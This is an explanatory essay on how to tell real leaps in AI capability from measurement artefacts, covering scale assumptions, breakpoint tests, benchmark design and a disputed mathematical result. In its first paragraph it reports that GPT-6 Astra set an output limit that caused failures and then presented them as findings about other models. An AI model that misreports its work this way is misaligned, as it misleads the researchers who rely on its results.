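The work scores don't form an interval scale either. Hong and colleagues warn that a score of 65% need not mean that models are 65% of the way to doing the job, because they may be meeting the easier requirements first. In one October task, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit in an experiment so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. A few requirements that rule out errors like this could be harder to meet than all the others together.

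### Claims that survive a change of scale

One way to test a claim about a leap is to check whether it still holds after stretching some parts of the ability scale and squeezing others, while keeping the models in the same order.

| Claim | What it needs |
|---|---|
| The new model is better than every earlier one | Order |
| The best open model matches the best closed model of seven months ago | Order and release dates |
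| GPT-4 to GPT-5 was a bigger step than GPT-4 to o1 | Order, since the first step contains the second |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 was a bigger step than GPT-3 to GPT-4 | Intervals |
| A model is seven months ahead of the trend | Intervals |
| Progress has doubled in speed | Intervals |

Two of these claims sound alike, but only one depends on the choice of scale. Mantell and Stewart report that the best open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, scores about the same in cybersecurity as the top closed models of six to seven months earlier. Stretching the scale can't change this lag, because measuring it only requires finding the date when closed models reached the same level. Epoch AI's estimate that Claude Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of its trend does depend on the scale, because it extends a line beyond the models that existed, and that line would bend on another scale.

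The steps between GPT generations show how much a comparison can depend on the scale's intervals. In a version of the fit that included older data, Ho and colleagues put GPT-3 at 1.01, GPT-4 at 1.62 and GPT-5 at 2.61. That makes the second step about 1.6 times the first, although many people had found it less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the change less noticeable, or that the sparse early data made the estimates unreliable. Lewis thinks the mismatch needs no explanation, because the relative size of the two steps comes from the modelling assumptions.

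That goes a little too far. People can often compare large differences without an exact scale, and Lewis himself allows that some transformations of the index would be ridiculous. A finding that progress became several times faster would hold under many plausible changes to the curve, though a finding that it became 20% faster might not.

The working definition of a real leap is a rise in ability faster than the earlier trend, so identifying one always requires a scale on which equal intervals represent equal differences in ability. Researchers can avoid some of this difficulty by making the claim about a quantity with natural units, such as the hours of human work a model can replace or the price customers will pay for it. The shape of the link function doesn't affect whether the hours have doubled, but a doubling in hours doesn't imply that the model's ability has doubled.

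## Statistical tests for a break in the trend

Two straight lines always fit a series of scores at least as well as one, so a better fit doesn't prove that progress changed speed. A test for a break has to show that the second line improves the fit by more than chance would, after allowing for the researcher's search for the break date. These tests mostly find that progress sped up in 2024, around the time reasoning models arrived. But a change in the benchmarks can also cause a break, and researchers still disagree about how much of this one came from the models.

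### One line or two

Piecewise regression fits a separate line on each side of a breakpoint. If t is the time in years since the breakpoint, and A is 0 before it and 1 after it, the equation is:

score = a + b × t + c × A + d × A × t

The old pace is b, the level shift is c and the slope change is d. Suppose an index rises by six points a year, jumps by four points, then rises by 14 points a year. Then b is 6, c is 4 and d is 8.

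Some analysts leave out the level shift c, forcing the two lines to meet at the breakpoint. This can move the estimated date. In the example, the later line, extended backward, crosses the earlier line half a year (4/8) before the jump, so a fit without c will tend to put the break too early.

The Chow test compares the errors that one line and two lines leave:

F = ((E₁ − E₂)/2) / (E₂/(n − 4))

E₁ is the sum of squared errors around a single line, E₂ is the sum around two lines, and n is the number of models. The second line adds two parameters, its own height and pace. A large F means these two parameters removed a lot of error.

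The standard tables for F assume that the researcher chose the date in advance. In practice, researchers usually run a Chow scan, which tries every possible date and keeps the one with the largest F. Twelve independent tries at the 5% level would give at least one false alarm 46% of the time. Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real figure is lower, but it is still well above 5%. A bootstrap corrects for the search:

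1. Fit a single line to the real data and keep the errors around it.
2. Build an artificial series by adding randomly drawn errors to that line. This series has no break.
3. Scan the artificial series for its best break date and record the largest F.
4. Repeat thousands of times. The p-value is the share of artificial series whose largest F is at least as big as the real one.

### Two measures from the same runs

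*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) applied this method to a benchmark of experimental research taste, defined as skill at designing experiments and drawing conclusions from them. On each of eight machine-learning problems, a model had up to 40 hours of computing time on one chip to produce the best solution it could. The model only proposed and interpreted experiments, while a separate AI agent, the same one for every model, wrote and ran the code. *TasteVal* compared each model with the best attempt by a human expert under the same limits.

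Two measures compare the model with the expert. The performance multiplier compares their final scores, on a scale where a weak starting solution gets 0 and the expert gets 1. The compute multiplier compares how much computing time each needed to reach the same score. If a model takes 20 hours of computing time to match what the expert achieved in 40, its compute multiplier is 2.

| | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier |
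|---|---|---|
| Date of largest F | December 11, 2025 | December 11, 2025 |
| Largest F | 26.5 | 7.2 |
| p-value from 3,000 artificial series | under 0.001 | 0.12 |
| Doubling time | 14.0 months before, 3.0 after | 14.6 months throughout |

The scan covered 17 frontier models. For the compute multiplier, a single line left 18% of the variation unexplained, and two lines left 4%. Putting those rounded figures into the formula gives (0.14/2)/(0.04/13), or about 23, close to the reported 26.5.

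The performance multiplier shows why correcting for the search over dates matters. With a date chosen in advance, an F of 7.2 for 17 models would have a p-value of about 0.008, and many researchers would announce a break. But the scan covered about a dozen dates, and the bootstrap p-value, which corrects for this, is 0.12.

A penalty for extra parameters can fail to correct this problem. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is n × ln(E/n) + k × ln(n), where E is the sum of squared errors and k is the number of parameters. A lower value is better. For the performance multiplier, the second line lowers the first term by 12.7, while its three extra parameters, including the break date, add 8.5 to the second term. The BIC would therefore favor a break that the bootstrap does not support. The standard penalty is too small because a break date that the researcher can put anywhere gives the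 curve more freedom than an ordinary parameter does.

A p-value of 0.12 isn't evidence that final scores kept growing at the same rate. Both measures have their largest F on the same date, and 17 models may be too few to reveal a modest change. But the two measures can also diverge because later improvements on a task usually take longer. Suppose the expert reaches a score of 0.80 after 10 hours, 0.95 after 20 and 1 after 40. Models that finish at 0.80, 0.95 and 1 then have compute multipliers of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The second gain in score is only a third of the first, yet each doubles the compute multiplier. Similarly, between Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.5, the compute multiplier rose from 0.84 to 2.30, while the performance multiplier rose only from 1.01 to 1.14.

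The speed at which recent models reach a given result is improving at an increasing rate, but there is no clear sign of the same acceleration in the quality of their final results. The gain in speed matters a great deal to a laboratory with limited computing time.

It is more certain that there was a break in the compute multiplier than when it happened. Jaffe and Sherburn randomly resampled the tasks and runs 1,000 times and repeated the scan each time. The break fell on December 11, the release date of GPT-5.2, in 48% of the draws, and at GPT-5.4 in another 20%. When they left out the two newest models, 82% of draws still showed a break. The doubling time after the break is somewhere between 1.7 and 5.0 months.

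### The break of April 2024

Ho and colleagues estimated models' abilities by joining 38 benchmarks on one scale, then looked for a break in the trend. The best date for a break was April 2024, when the leading models' rate of improvement rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a ratio of 1.95. The detector was set to flag a break at a ratio of 2, so it narrowly failed to flag this one. With the sparse data from before 2023 included, the ratio was 1.7.

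Epoch AI later reported that growth in its index sped up by 90% in the same month, from about eight points a year to about 15, though it warned that the estimates for models from before 2023 are very uncertain. It also found that METR's time horizons began growing 40% faster in October 2024. Ho and colleagues put that acceleration at 75%, almost twice as high, based on METR's suggestion that the doubling time had fallen from seven months to four.

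Reasoning models could still be the cause of the break, even though April 2024 is five months before OpenAI released the first ones. The early date could come from leaving out the level shift. In Epoch AI's data, one of those first models, o1-mini, scored 136.6 in September 2024, about four points above the best non-reasoning model released that month. That gap, with a pace of six points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 for reasoning models, matches the earlier example and makes the two lines cross in March 2024. A fit that makes the lines meet could easily put the break in April even if nothing changed until September.

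Ho and colleagues tested their detector on simulated models and benchmarks. When progress doubled in speed and noise was moderate, it flagged the change within two to three months. More noise delayed detection considerably. When progress was steady, the detector still gave a false alarm 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record.

Suppose an analyst thinks, before looking at the data, that there is a 20% chance that progress has doubled in speed, and assume that the detector catches 90% of real accelerations. In 100 such situations, the detector would catch 18 of the 20 real accelerations and raise about 30 false alarms in the other 80. An alarm therefore increases the probability of a real acceleration from 20% to only 37%. That probability would be 62% with the lowest false-alarm rate and 29% with the highest. Ho and colleagues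 recommend using the detector to flag possible accelerations for further study, alongside other evidence.

### Predicting models that came later

In April 2026, Epoch AI tried a different approach, which was to ask which curves best predict models released after the data used to fit them. Extra parameters let a curve follow the noise in past scores, but that usually makes its predictions worse. A break also isn't the only alternative to a straight line, since a trend that bends gradually will fail a Chow test too. The study therefore compared eight curves:

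| Curve | What it assumes about progress |
|---|---|
| Single line | Constant pace |
| Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | A possible jump and a new pace |
| Line with an optional breakpoint | A new pace, if the BIC favours one |
| Line with a logarithmic term | Slight acceleration |
| Quadratic | A pace that rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | A pace that keeps rising, by an amount the data determine |
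| Exponential | A pace that rises by a fixed percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | A pace that becomes infinite on a particular date |

Epoch AI fitted each curve to four measures: its main index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index based on the coding benchmark WeirdML. For the main index, the first fit used only models released up to June 2024. The researchers measured how far off each curve's predictions for later models were, then added one more model to the fitting data and repeated the process. They had decided beforehand to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the next six months.

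Frequent releases can look like faster progress in such data. To guard against this, the researchers repeated the comparison twice, first with daily values filled in between successive record-setting models, then with only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The broad conclusions were the same each time.

For the three measures that accelerated, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions overall, but several other accelerating curves also did well. The study is therefore stronger evidence that progress sped up than that the change was sudden. To see how stable the rankings were, the researchers removed one observation or one block of days at a time and checked whether a different curve came out best. They describe this as an approximate technique, not a formal test.

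The separate lines have an advantage in this comparison because the analyst has to specify which of the later models are reasoning models. Nobody could have used the second line to forecast the jump, since there were no reasoning models to fit it to before September 2024. Its success does show that reasoning models followed a steeper trend once they existed.

On the fourth measure, WeirdML, a single line fitted best. Epoch AI suggests this is because WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't been training models for. The statistical test was also weak, because the first fit included models up to January 2025, so every prediction was for models released after the supposed break.

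The three measures that did accelerate rely heavily on programming and mathematics. Both fields are well suited to reinforcement learning because computers can check answers automatically, so progress may not have sped up as much in other kinds of work. The split also doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because within the same few months developers began using more computation to produce each answer and more reinforcement learning after the initial training.

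### Could the tests have caused the bend?

Three measures that agree are much better evidence than one if their errors are unrelated. If a second measure had the same error rates as the detector above and also raised an alarm, the probability of a real acceleration would rise from 37% to 58%. A third alarm would raise it to 77%. If a single flaw had caused all three alarms, the probability would stay at about 37%.

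One plausible flaw of this kind is that the tests changed at about the same time as the models. Many benchmarks released since 2024 cover mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. Suppose that models' knowledge improves steadily by one unit a year and their reasoning by two. If the tests are 80% knowledge and 20% reasoning, ability seems to rise by 1.2 units a year. If the proportions are then reversed, it seems to rise by 1.8, so progress looks 50% faster although neither ability has accelerated.

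The newer benchmarks' higher discrimination adds to the problem, because a given gain in ability raises their scores more. METR's task set could have the same problem. Its shortest tasks, which take people up to about a minute, come from a separate collection of single actions in software work. The longer tasks need many correct steps in a row, so a small gain in accuracy per step can greatly raise the chance of finishing them. The score of a model that improves at a steady rate would therefore rise faster once it had mastered the short tasks. The trend in METR's raw scores bends at around 25%, close to where the short tasks run out.

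This explanation accounts for several puzzling results. WeirdML, a single benchmark with relatively low discrimination, shows no bend. The mathematics index, whose tests differ less in discrimination than those in the main index, appears to have a smaller bend. A mismatch between short and long tasks would also help explain why Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon fell when METR changed the model's failures on easy tasks to passes.

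The index scores of non-reasoning models add some support. In Epoch AI's data, the best score among them rose from 126.2 in March 2023 to 130 in June 2024, or about three points a year. It then rose to 137.6 with GPT-4.5 in February 2025, or about 11 points a year. The later models didn't write out long reasoning before answering, so that technique can't be the direct cause of the faster pace. A change in the tests could explain it, but so could better training methods. The early pace is also uncertain, because the 90% interval for GPT-4 runs from 121 to 130. If GPT-4's score were 121, the early pace would be about seven points a year.

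Other evidence suggests that the tests don't account for the whole bend. A change in the tests over time can't by itself explain why o1-mini scored four points more than the best non-reasoning model released in the same month. Tests that favour reasoning might have exaggerated the gap, but the reasoning models would still have had to be better at reasoning to benefit from them.

Discrimination can explain only part of the acceleration. The index estimates a separate discrimination for each benchmark, so steeper tests inflate the trend only if the fit underestimates how steep they are. It probably does somewhat, because the fitting procedure penalizes extreme values. Without that penalty, the newer benchmarks have about twice the discrimination of the older ones instead of 1.5 times. The fit could therefore overstate recent gains by roughly a third (2/1.5). Correcting for this would reduce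 the acceleration from 1.95 times to about 1.5 times. The mathematics index, which estimates the discrimination of individual questions, also accelerated.

A partial distortion therefore seems more likely than a complete one. Neither Epoch AI nor METR appears to have published a direct reply, and their existing checks don't settle the question. Ho and colleagues found a similar overall pace when they left out benchmarks at random, but removing them at random leaves the balance between old and new benchmarks roughly unchanged.

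A simulation could test the explanation more directly. Researchers would simulate the scores of models that improve at a constant rate on the real benchmarks, keeping the benchmarks' actual release dates, estimated discriminations and missing results. They would then fit the index and search for a break in the usual way. If they often found an acceleration of 1.95 times, the one in the real data would be poor evidence of faster progress. Ho and colleagues made their simulated benchmarks harder at a steady rate, but they don't describe giving the later ones higher discriminations.

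The other useful reanalysis would keep the tests comparable throughout. For the index, it would use questions that separate strong models from weak ones about equally well, and a constant mix of subjects, from 2023 on. For time horizons, it would fit the short and long tasks separately or leave out the short ones. If the bend remained at close to its full size, the distortion could not be the main cause. If the bend disappeared, the result would be harder to interpret, because early models fail most of the long tasks, which might leave too little data from before 2024 to detect a change.

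### The plateau forecast for 2026

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued that a slowdown was at least as plausible as an acceleration. They fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models. The curve's inflection point, where growth starts to slow, was June 6, 2025. METR had said that such a curve put the inflection point far in the future.

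They also proposed a model with two parts:

time horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The base part covers what a model can do without trained reasoning. Each part follows its own S-curve over time, and the two constants set their sizes. The reasoning part is zero for non-reasoning models. In the fitted version, the base part reached its inflection point in November 2024, and the reasoning part was forecast to reach its own on June 6, 2026. The forecast stayed close to METR's exponential trend until about July 2026, then levelled off.

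The simple S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential curve. This gap is not decisive, because the two curves were fitted to different targets. Ge and colleagues minimized errors in the time horizon itself, so a 20-minute error for a recent model counts for far more than a tenfold error for GPT-2, whose horizon was about two seconds. METR minimized errors in the logarithm of the horizon, which gives the tenfold error more weight. All the comparisons also used the same data for fitting and testing. Ge and colleagues acknowledge both problems and present the plateau as a credible alternative, not a firm forecast.

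The supporting theorem is about the product of several S-curves whose inflection points are evenly spaced. The product first grows exponentially, then more slowly each time an S-curve levels off, and finally reaches a plateau. On a logarithmic scale, its growth only slows down, so the theorem doesn't explain the acceleration of 2024. The fitted model can produce this acceleration because its reasoning part switches on when the first reasoning models appear.

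An S-curve of this type is at half its maximum at the inflection point, so both versions can be checked. The simple curve implies that time horizons will never be more than twice their June 2025 level. GPT-5 came out two months later with a horizon of about three hours, so the limit would be roughly six hours. METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is twice that, and even the corrected figures of seven or eight hours exceed it. The simple curve had therefore probably failed by February 2026, the month it was published.

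The two-part model allows more growth. After June 2026, the reasoning part could at most double, and so could the base part, which was already past its inflection point. Time horizons could therefore rise no more than fourfold. METR's measurements are a poor check on this because they are unreliable above 16 hours. METR (2026) also pointed out in January that its tasks don't come from a well-defined population, so different reasonable extrapolations could give quite different trends.

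The Epoch Capabilities Index provides an indirect check. In Epoch AI's data, Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 on June 9, 2026, three days after the predicted inflection point. Claude Fable 5.2 had raised the record to 174 by November. The record rose 11.5 points in those five months, when the trend since September 2024 would have added about six. Under the formula that Ho and colleagues fitted between ability and time horizons, that gain corresponds to roughly a sixfold increase in time horizons, which is more than the two-part model allows.

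The sixfold figure is approximate. The formula comes from models no newer than GPT-5, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a change to the index's statistical method on November 4, so the June and November scores may not be strictly comparable. For the same reasons, the fast gain since June is not yet good evidence of another acceleration, though the index shows no sign of levelling off.

Ge and colleagues made their forecast conditional on no further breakthrough as important as reasoning. A defender could say that one must have happened in the second half of 2026. To make the hypothesis testable, its supporters would need to define such a breakthrough in advance, using something other than the scores it is meant to explain.

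## Designing a test that can tell a leap from an artefact

Researchers may never fully settle what happened in 2024, because the tests changed along with the models. They could avoid this problem with a future model by fixing the items, the test conditions and a forecast before anyone sees its scores. They would then run the test on the new model and several older models.

### Choosing and checking the items

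The items should be spread evenly over a wide range of difficulty. For example, imagine two tests, one with every item at a difficulty of 3 and the other with difficulties spaced evenly from 0 to 6. On both, the chance of solving an item is 1/(1 + e^(−2 × (ability − difficulty))).

| Ability | All items at difficulty 3 | Items spread from 0 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 18% |
| 2 | 12% | 33% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% |
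| 4 | 88% | 67% |
| 5 | 98% | 82% |

As ability rises one unit at a time, scores on the first test rise by 10, 38, 38 and 10 points, while scores on the second rise by about 16 points each time. The even spread makes the second test less precise at an ability of 3, where it needs three times as many items as the first for an equally precise estimate, because most of its items are much too easy or too hard. At an ability of 5, though, each of its items gives about four times as much information as an item on the first test.

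When test makers release a new version, they should keep some old questions in it as anchor items. For example, the best model might score 80% on one version and its successor 60% on the next. If the two models score 70% and 82% on 100 anchor items that appear in both versions, the successor is probably better and the rest of the new version is harder. Test makers can also link tests by running the same models on both, but anchor items still work after a company has withdrawn its older models.

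Anchor items can leak into training data as they age. Keeping them private reduces that risk, though it may not prevent saturation. Test makers can also write fresh variants, which keep the structure of an old item but change its numbers, names or details. Both models should take both sets:

| | Old items | Fresh variants |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 60% | 58% |
| New model | 75% | 65% |
| Gain | 15 points | 7 points |

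The older model loses only two points on the variants, so the variants are barely harder than the old items. The new model loses ten, which suggests that about eight points of its gain came from exposure to the old items. But this comparison is noisy. If a quarter of the items change between right and wrong from one model to the next, each set would need about 300 items for an eight-point difference to clearly exceed chance.

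People should audit the answer keys and grading scripts before the new model takes the test. If they wait and check only the items it failed, their corrections can only raise its score, and the older models get no such help. A fair audit includes a random sample of items, hides which model gave which answer, and applies every correction to all the models.

### Rating difficulty without using scores

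Spreading items evenly requires some measure of their difficulty. A measure that comes from models' success rates can shift whenever new models join the comparison. Zhou and colleagues avoided this by rating what each question demands. They wrote rubrics for 18 kinds of demand:

- 11 cognitive demands, such as logical reasoning and attention.
- Five areas of knowledge, such as natural science.
- Atypicality, or how unlikely it is that the question has appeared elsewhere.
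- Volume, which rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person would need.

Each rubric describes levels from 0 to "5 or above", with three example questions per level. GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions, producing nearly 290,000 ratings. Five people also rated a sample and reached a consensus. The rank correlation between that consensus and GPT-4o's ratings averaged 0.86.

To measure a model's ability on one scale, the researchers use only questions on which no other demand is rated higher. They fit an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate at each level, and its ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama 3.1 405B scored 62% on the questions selected for natural science and had an ability of 4.3. If the test contained 500 copies of each level-5 question, the model's score would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3 because its success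 rate at each level would be the same. Adding other models to the comparison wouldn't change its ability score either.

The ratings also predict which questions a model will get right. Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each of 15 models, then checked how often it gave a higher chance of success to a question the model had solved than to one it had failed. Guessing would score 50%. The predictors averaged 84% on familiar kinds of task, 81% on new tasks and 75% on entirely new benchmarks. A language model they trained to predict success from the questions' text also scored 84% on familiar tasks, but only 79% on new ones.

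A test maker could use such ratings to match two versions of a test for difficulty before any model takes them. The ratings could also help explain a gain. Improvement on questions that demand a lot of logical reasoning would fit a leap in reasoning, while improvement only on questions with low atypicality would suggest memorisation.

The existing set has too few very hard questions for this purpose. The best models still solved a fair share of the level-5 questions, and that level groups hard questions with nearly impossible ones. The predictions also got worse on new benchmarks, mainly for reasoning models, which matter most to the current debate. And because an AI model produces the ratings, testers would need to use the same rater for every version or check that a new rater agrees with the old one.

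### Equal conditions and repeated runs

The older models should take the test again in the same harness and with the same budget as the new one. METR (2026) explains that a single fixed budget is enough when scores level off at fairly low spending, but is less useful when scores keep rising as spending increases. In No Priors' *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (2026), the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown describes a case in which unequal budgets hid an improvement. GPT-5.5 was only a few points better than GPT-5.4 on some published benchmarks. But GPT-5.4 thinks for much longer at its maximum setting, and Brown says GPT-5.5 is substantially better when both have the same thinking time.

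Testers can't rely on waiting for scores to level off because, Brown says, some models can keep improving for weeks. He proposes plotting performance against computing power, as he also does in his conference talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) studied the same problem by testing up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that newer models gain disproportionately from extra computation and that fixed budgets cut off the longest and hardest tasks first.

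The gap between two models may differ at each token budget. Say an older model scores 40%, 50% and 55% with 100,000, one million and ten million tokens per item, and a new one scores 42%, 57% and 72%. The new model leads by two points at the smallest budget, seven at the middle one and 17 at the largest. Any forecast therefore has to come with the budget it applies to.

Repeated runs show how much of the difference between two models is luck. If a model has an even chance of passing each of 50 items, two runs of that same model will disagree on about 25 of them. Testers can measure this background rate by comparing the older model with itself. Extra runs can't replace extra items, though, because the choice of items is also partly luck. On METR's tasks, a model usually passes every run or fails every run, so testers would learn more from another task than from another run.

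### A paired test for a gain

When two models take the same test, testers can compare them item by item. Suppose that the old model solves 120 of 200 items and the new one solves 150:

| | New model solves | New model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old model solves | 110 | 10 |
| Old model fails | 40 | 40 |

McNemar's test uses only the 50 items on which the models differ. If they were equally good, those items should split about evenly between gains and losses. The statistic measures how uneven the split is:

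(gained − lost)² / (gained + lost) = (40 − 10)² / (40 + 10) = 18

Equally good models would produce a statistic this large only about once in 45,000 tests. Treating the scores as coming from two separate sets of items would give only about 10.5, because this ignores how often the models agree. McNemar's test needs one pass or fail per item. If each model attempts each item several times, testers can instead compare the models' average success on each item and resample the items to estimate the uncertainty.

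The new model is almost certainly better at items like these. Its gain is 15 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8 to 22. But the test compares only two models, so it can't show whether progress was faster than before.

### Beating a forecast made beforehand

The old model's odds of success were 120 to 80, or 1.5, and the new model's are 150 to 50, or 3. The odds have therefore doubled. Whether that counts as a leap depends on how fast they had been growing:

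| Usual growth in odds per release | Forecast for the new model | What a score of 75% would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 64% | Faster than the trend |
| 1.5 times | 69% | Possibly faster, but within the error |
| 2 times | 75% | On trend |
| 3 times | 82% | Slower than the trend |

McNemar's statistic is 18 in every row. The forecast also has error. If such forecasts are typically off by four points, the new model would need to beat the forecast by about ten points instead of seven, and the result in the first row would only just meet that threshold.

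The forecaster should publish the prediction before the model's release, together with the items, harness, budget, scoring rule, curve and margin of error. Forecasting for a single date avoids the search over possible dates that breakpoint tests have to correct for. The forecaster also has to name one main measure, because with ten independent measures and no real change in pace, there is a 22% chance that at least one will land above its 95% interval.

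### Predicting when the score will jump

A forecast can also test whether all-or-nothing scoring caused a jump. Alpay and Alakkad (2026), in *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence*, propose the following protocol:

1. Score models of different sizes with both the original metric and a continuous one, such as the probability they give to the right answer.
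2. Fit a curve to the continuous scores from before the jump.
3. Use the curve to predict the size at which the original score will rise.
4. Compare the prediction with the observed jump.

Their formula assumes that the chance of error is at most a/λ^α, where λ is the model's scale and a and α are constants that researchers estimate from the data. The chance of a correct answer then reaches a threshold τ no later than this scale:

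λ = (a/(1 − τ))^(1/α)

If a and α are both 1 and the threshold is 90%, the formula gives a limit of 10 for the scale. If the error is exactly a/λ^α, the chance of success rises only from 88.9% to 90% between scales 9 and 10, but a pass-or-fail score with a 90% cutoff jumps from 0 to 1. When an answer has k parts that must all be right, the limit is multiplied by k^(1/α), so in this example it rises from 10 to 20 for a two-part answer.

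The same method works for a task with many steps. Imagine models trained with 1, 2 and 4 units of computation that make errors on 20%, 14% and 10% of steps. They solve about 1%, 5% and 12% of 20-step tasks. Extending the error curve to 16 units predicts errors on 5% of steps and success on 36% of tasks. The real model could then produce any of these results:

| Steps with errors | Tasks solved | Likely explanation |
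|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36% | Steady improvement that strict scoring makes look sudden |
| 2.5% | 60% | Faster improvement than the trend predicts |
| 5% | 60% | Errors that cluster in fewer tasks |

The full-answer score is the same in the last two rows, and only the partial score separates them.

Alpay and Alakkad say that a jump in the continuous measure itself would count against the metric explanation. Their data come close to showing one. They gave nine models six problems that each required two correct numbers. Eight models solved none, and Qwen3 14B solved all six. Alpay and Alakkad attribute this jump to the scoring rule, but partial credit also jumped, from at most about one point out of six for the other models to all six for Qwen3 14B.

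That result doesn't establish a real leap either. The test used only six problems, the models came from five companies, and Qwen3 14B was the only one built to reason at length. The researchers didn't fit a curve to the weaker models' results and use it to predict the crossing, so they haven't yet tested their protocol on trained models. Hu and colleagues came closer by using small models' rare successes to forecast a larger model's score on programming problems.

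### A mathematical breakthrough without a control

On May 20, OpenAI (2026) announced that an unreleased general-purpose model had disproved a famous conjecture in geometry. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In 1946 Paul Erdős found a grid arrangement in which the number of such pairs grows slightly faster than n, and he conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. The model proved that some arrangements have at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero.

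In *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) give a simplified proof that they checked themselves. They report that the model produced the original mathematics in one shot, and that people then used OpenAI's Codex to improve the presentation. The result is correct and important, but it doesn't by itself show that the new model was a leap over earlier ones, because that depends on what the earlier models could have done with the same problem.

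The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* objects that, without a control, the success might have come from searching many problems, from something unusually easy about this one, or from better prompts. The essay also reports that the mathematician Xiao Ma got GPT-5.5 Pro, which was already available to the public, to reproduce the disproof. Based on its author's reading of the transcript, the essay says the model learned that a disproof existed, produced a few "profound ideas" on request, and expanded one of them.

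Timothy Gowers, one of the mathematicians who wrote the *Remarks*, offers a way to think about how much such hints give away. He suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. A rough version is 2^k + t, where k is the length of the hints in bits and t is the time the expert then needs. The first term is 2^k because an expert without the hints could try all 2^k possibilities.

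"Look for a counterexample" might take only one bit to write down, since the main alternative is "look for a proof". Gowers argues that the instruction was worth more than one bit here, because most experts believed the conjecture and he had never thought of trying to disprove it. If a model looks for a counterexample in one of every 20 attempts and succeeds in 40% of those, its unaided success rate is 2%. Telling it that the conjecture is false raises the rate to 40% without changing its mathematical skill.

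However, this hint is easy to automate. A harness could run half of the attempts with the hint that the conjecture is false and the other half with the hint that it is true, which would only double the number of attempts needed. Choosing the most promising idea is a bigger problem for the comparison if the person choosing already knows the proof. A fairer rerun would pursue every idea the model suggested.

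Ma's rerun suggests that GPT-5.5 Pro could already work out the argument when given hints, which weakens any claim that the skill first appeared in the unreleased model. But a single success with hints doesn't show how often GPT-5.5 Pro would find the proof alone, or how much computation it would need. Brown replied that the new model makes such discoveries easier. According to the summary of his No Priors interview, he also said that GPT-5.5 can disprove the conjecture with enough computation and a suitable harness. Both models may therefore be able to do it, but with very different amounts of computation.

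OpenAI measured its models' success rate on the problem with varying amounts of computation, and the blog post *OpenAI Model Autonomously Solves 80-Year-Old Geometry Conjecture* (2026) puts the highest rate at 48%. If that is right, the original success wasn't a fluke. A rate that high also makes it practical to use GPT-5.5 Pro as a control. A model with a 48% success rate would fail ten attempts in a row only about one time in 700, so ten unaided failures by GPT-5.5 Pro with the same computation budget would be strong evidence of a real difference. Those failures wouldn't show that GPT-5.5 Pro could never succeed, because its true rate could still be as high as 26%.

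The choice of problem also matters. OpenAI had tested the model on a collection of Erdős's problems, and this was the one that became famous. If two models each have a 5% chance of solving any problem in a collection, and researchers pick one that the first model solved, the second will fail it 95% of the time. A fair comparison would therefore give older models the whole collection.

On problems like this one, a rerun with a small budget could miss an ability that depends on persistence. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman says that AI systems can pursue difficult approaches for longer than mathematicians "without getting overwhelmed".

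Hindsight is a growing problem for reruns because the proof is now public. Lean's *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false* outlines it for use with the Lean proof checker. A model trained after May 2026 may have been trained on it, and an older model with web access can look it up. A clean rerun needs a model whose training ended earlier, with web search switched off. Even that doesn't remove all hindsight, because the person writing the prompt knows the answer.

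Hints could also allow partial credit on open problems. Testers would write a series of increasingly helpful hints, then record how many each model needs before it finds a proof. If successive models had needed six, four and two hints, a proof without any hints would continue a steady trend.

### From an observed pattern to the next check

| Observed pattern | Likely cause | Next check | Cost or limit |
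|---|---|---|---|
| Full-answer scores jump while partial credit stays on trend | All-or-nothing scoring | Predict full-answer scores from the error rate | Many tasks have no steps that testers can grade |
| Scores rise on old items but much less on fresh variants | Memorised answers | Give older models the same variants | Variants are slow to write and may differ in difficulty |
| Progress speeds up when a new test arrives | A change in difficulty | Compare anchor items or rerun older models | Anchors can leak, and companies withdraw models |
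| The gain shrinks in the same harness or at the same budget | A better setup or more computation | Run all the models at several budgets | High budgets are expensive, and one harness may suit some models better |
| The gain appears only in one familiar format | Practice | Change the format or give every model equal practice | Equal practice requires permission to train the models |
| Every model fails the same items | Faulty items or a real limit | Have experts solve them without seeing the key | Experts are expensive and may disagree |
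| The new model is better but within the forecast's error | Steady progress, or a leap too small to detect | Add items and test the next release | The answer may take months |
| Full and partial scores both beat the forecast on fresh items | A real leap | Repeat with new items and later models | One release can't show whether the faster pace will last |

The full design, with four models, 400 items, five runs and three budgets, requires 24,000 attempts. At an average of $2 each, that is $48,000, not counting the cost of writing and auditing the items. Testers could save money by running every model on all the items at one budget and on only a random sample of them at the other two.

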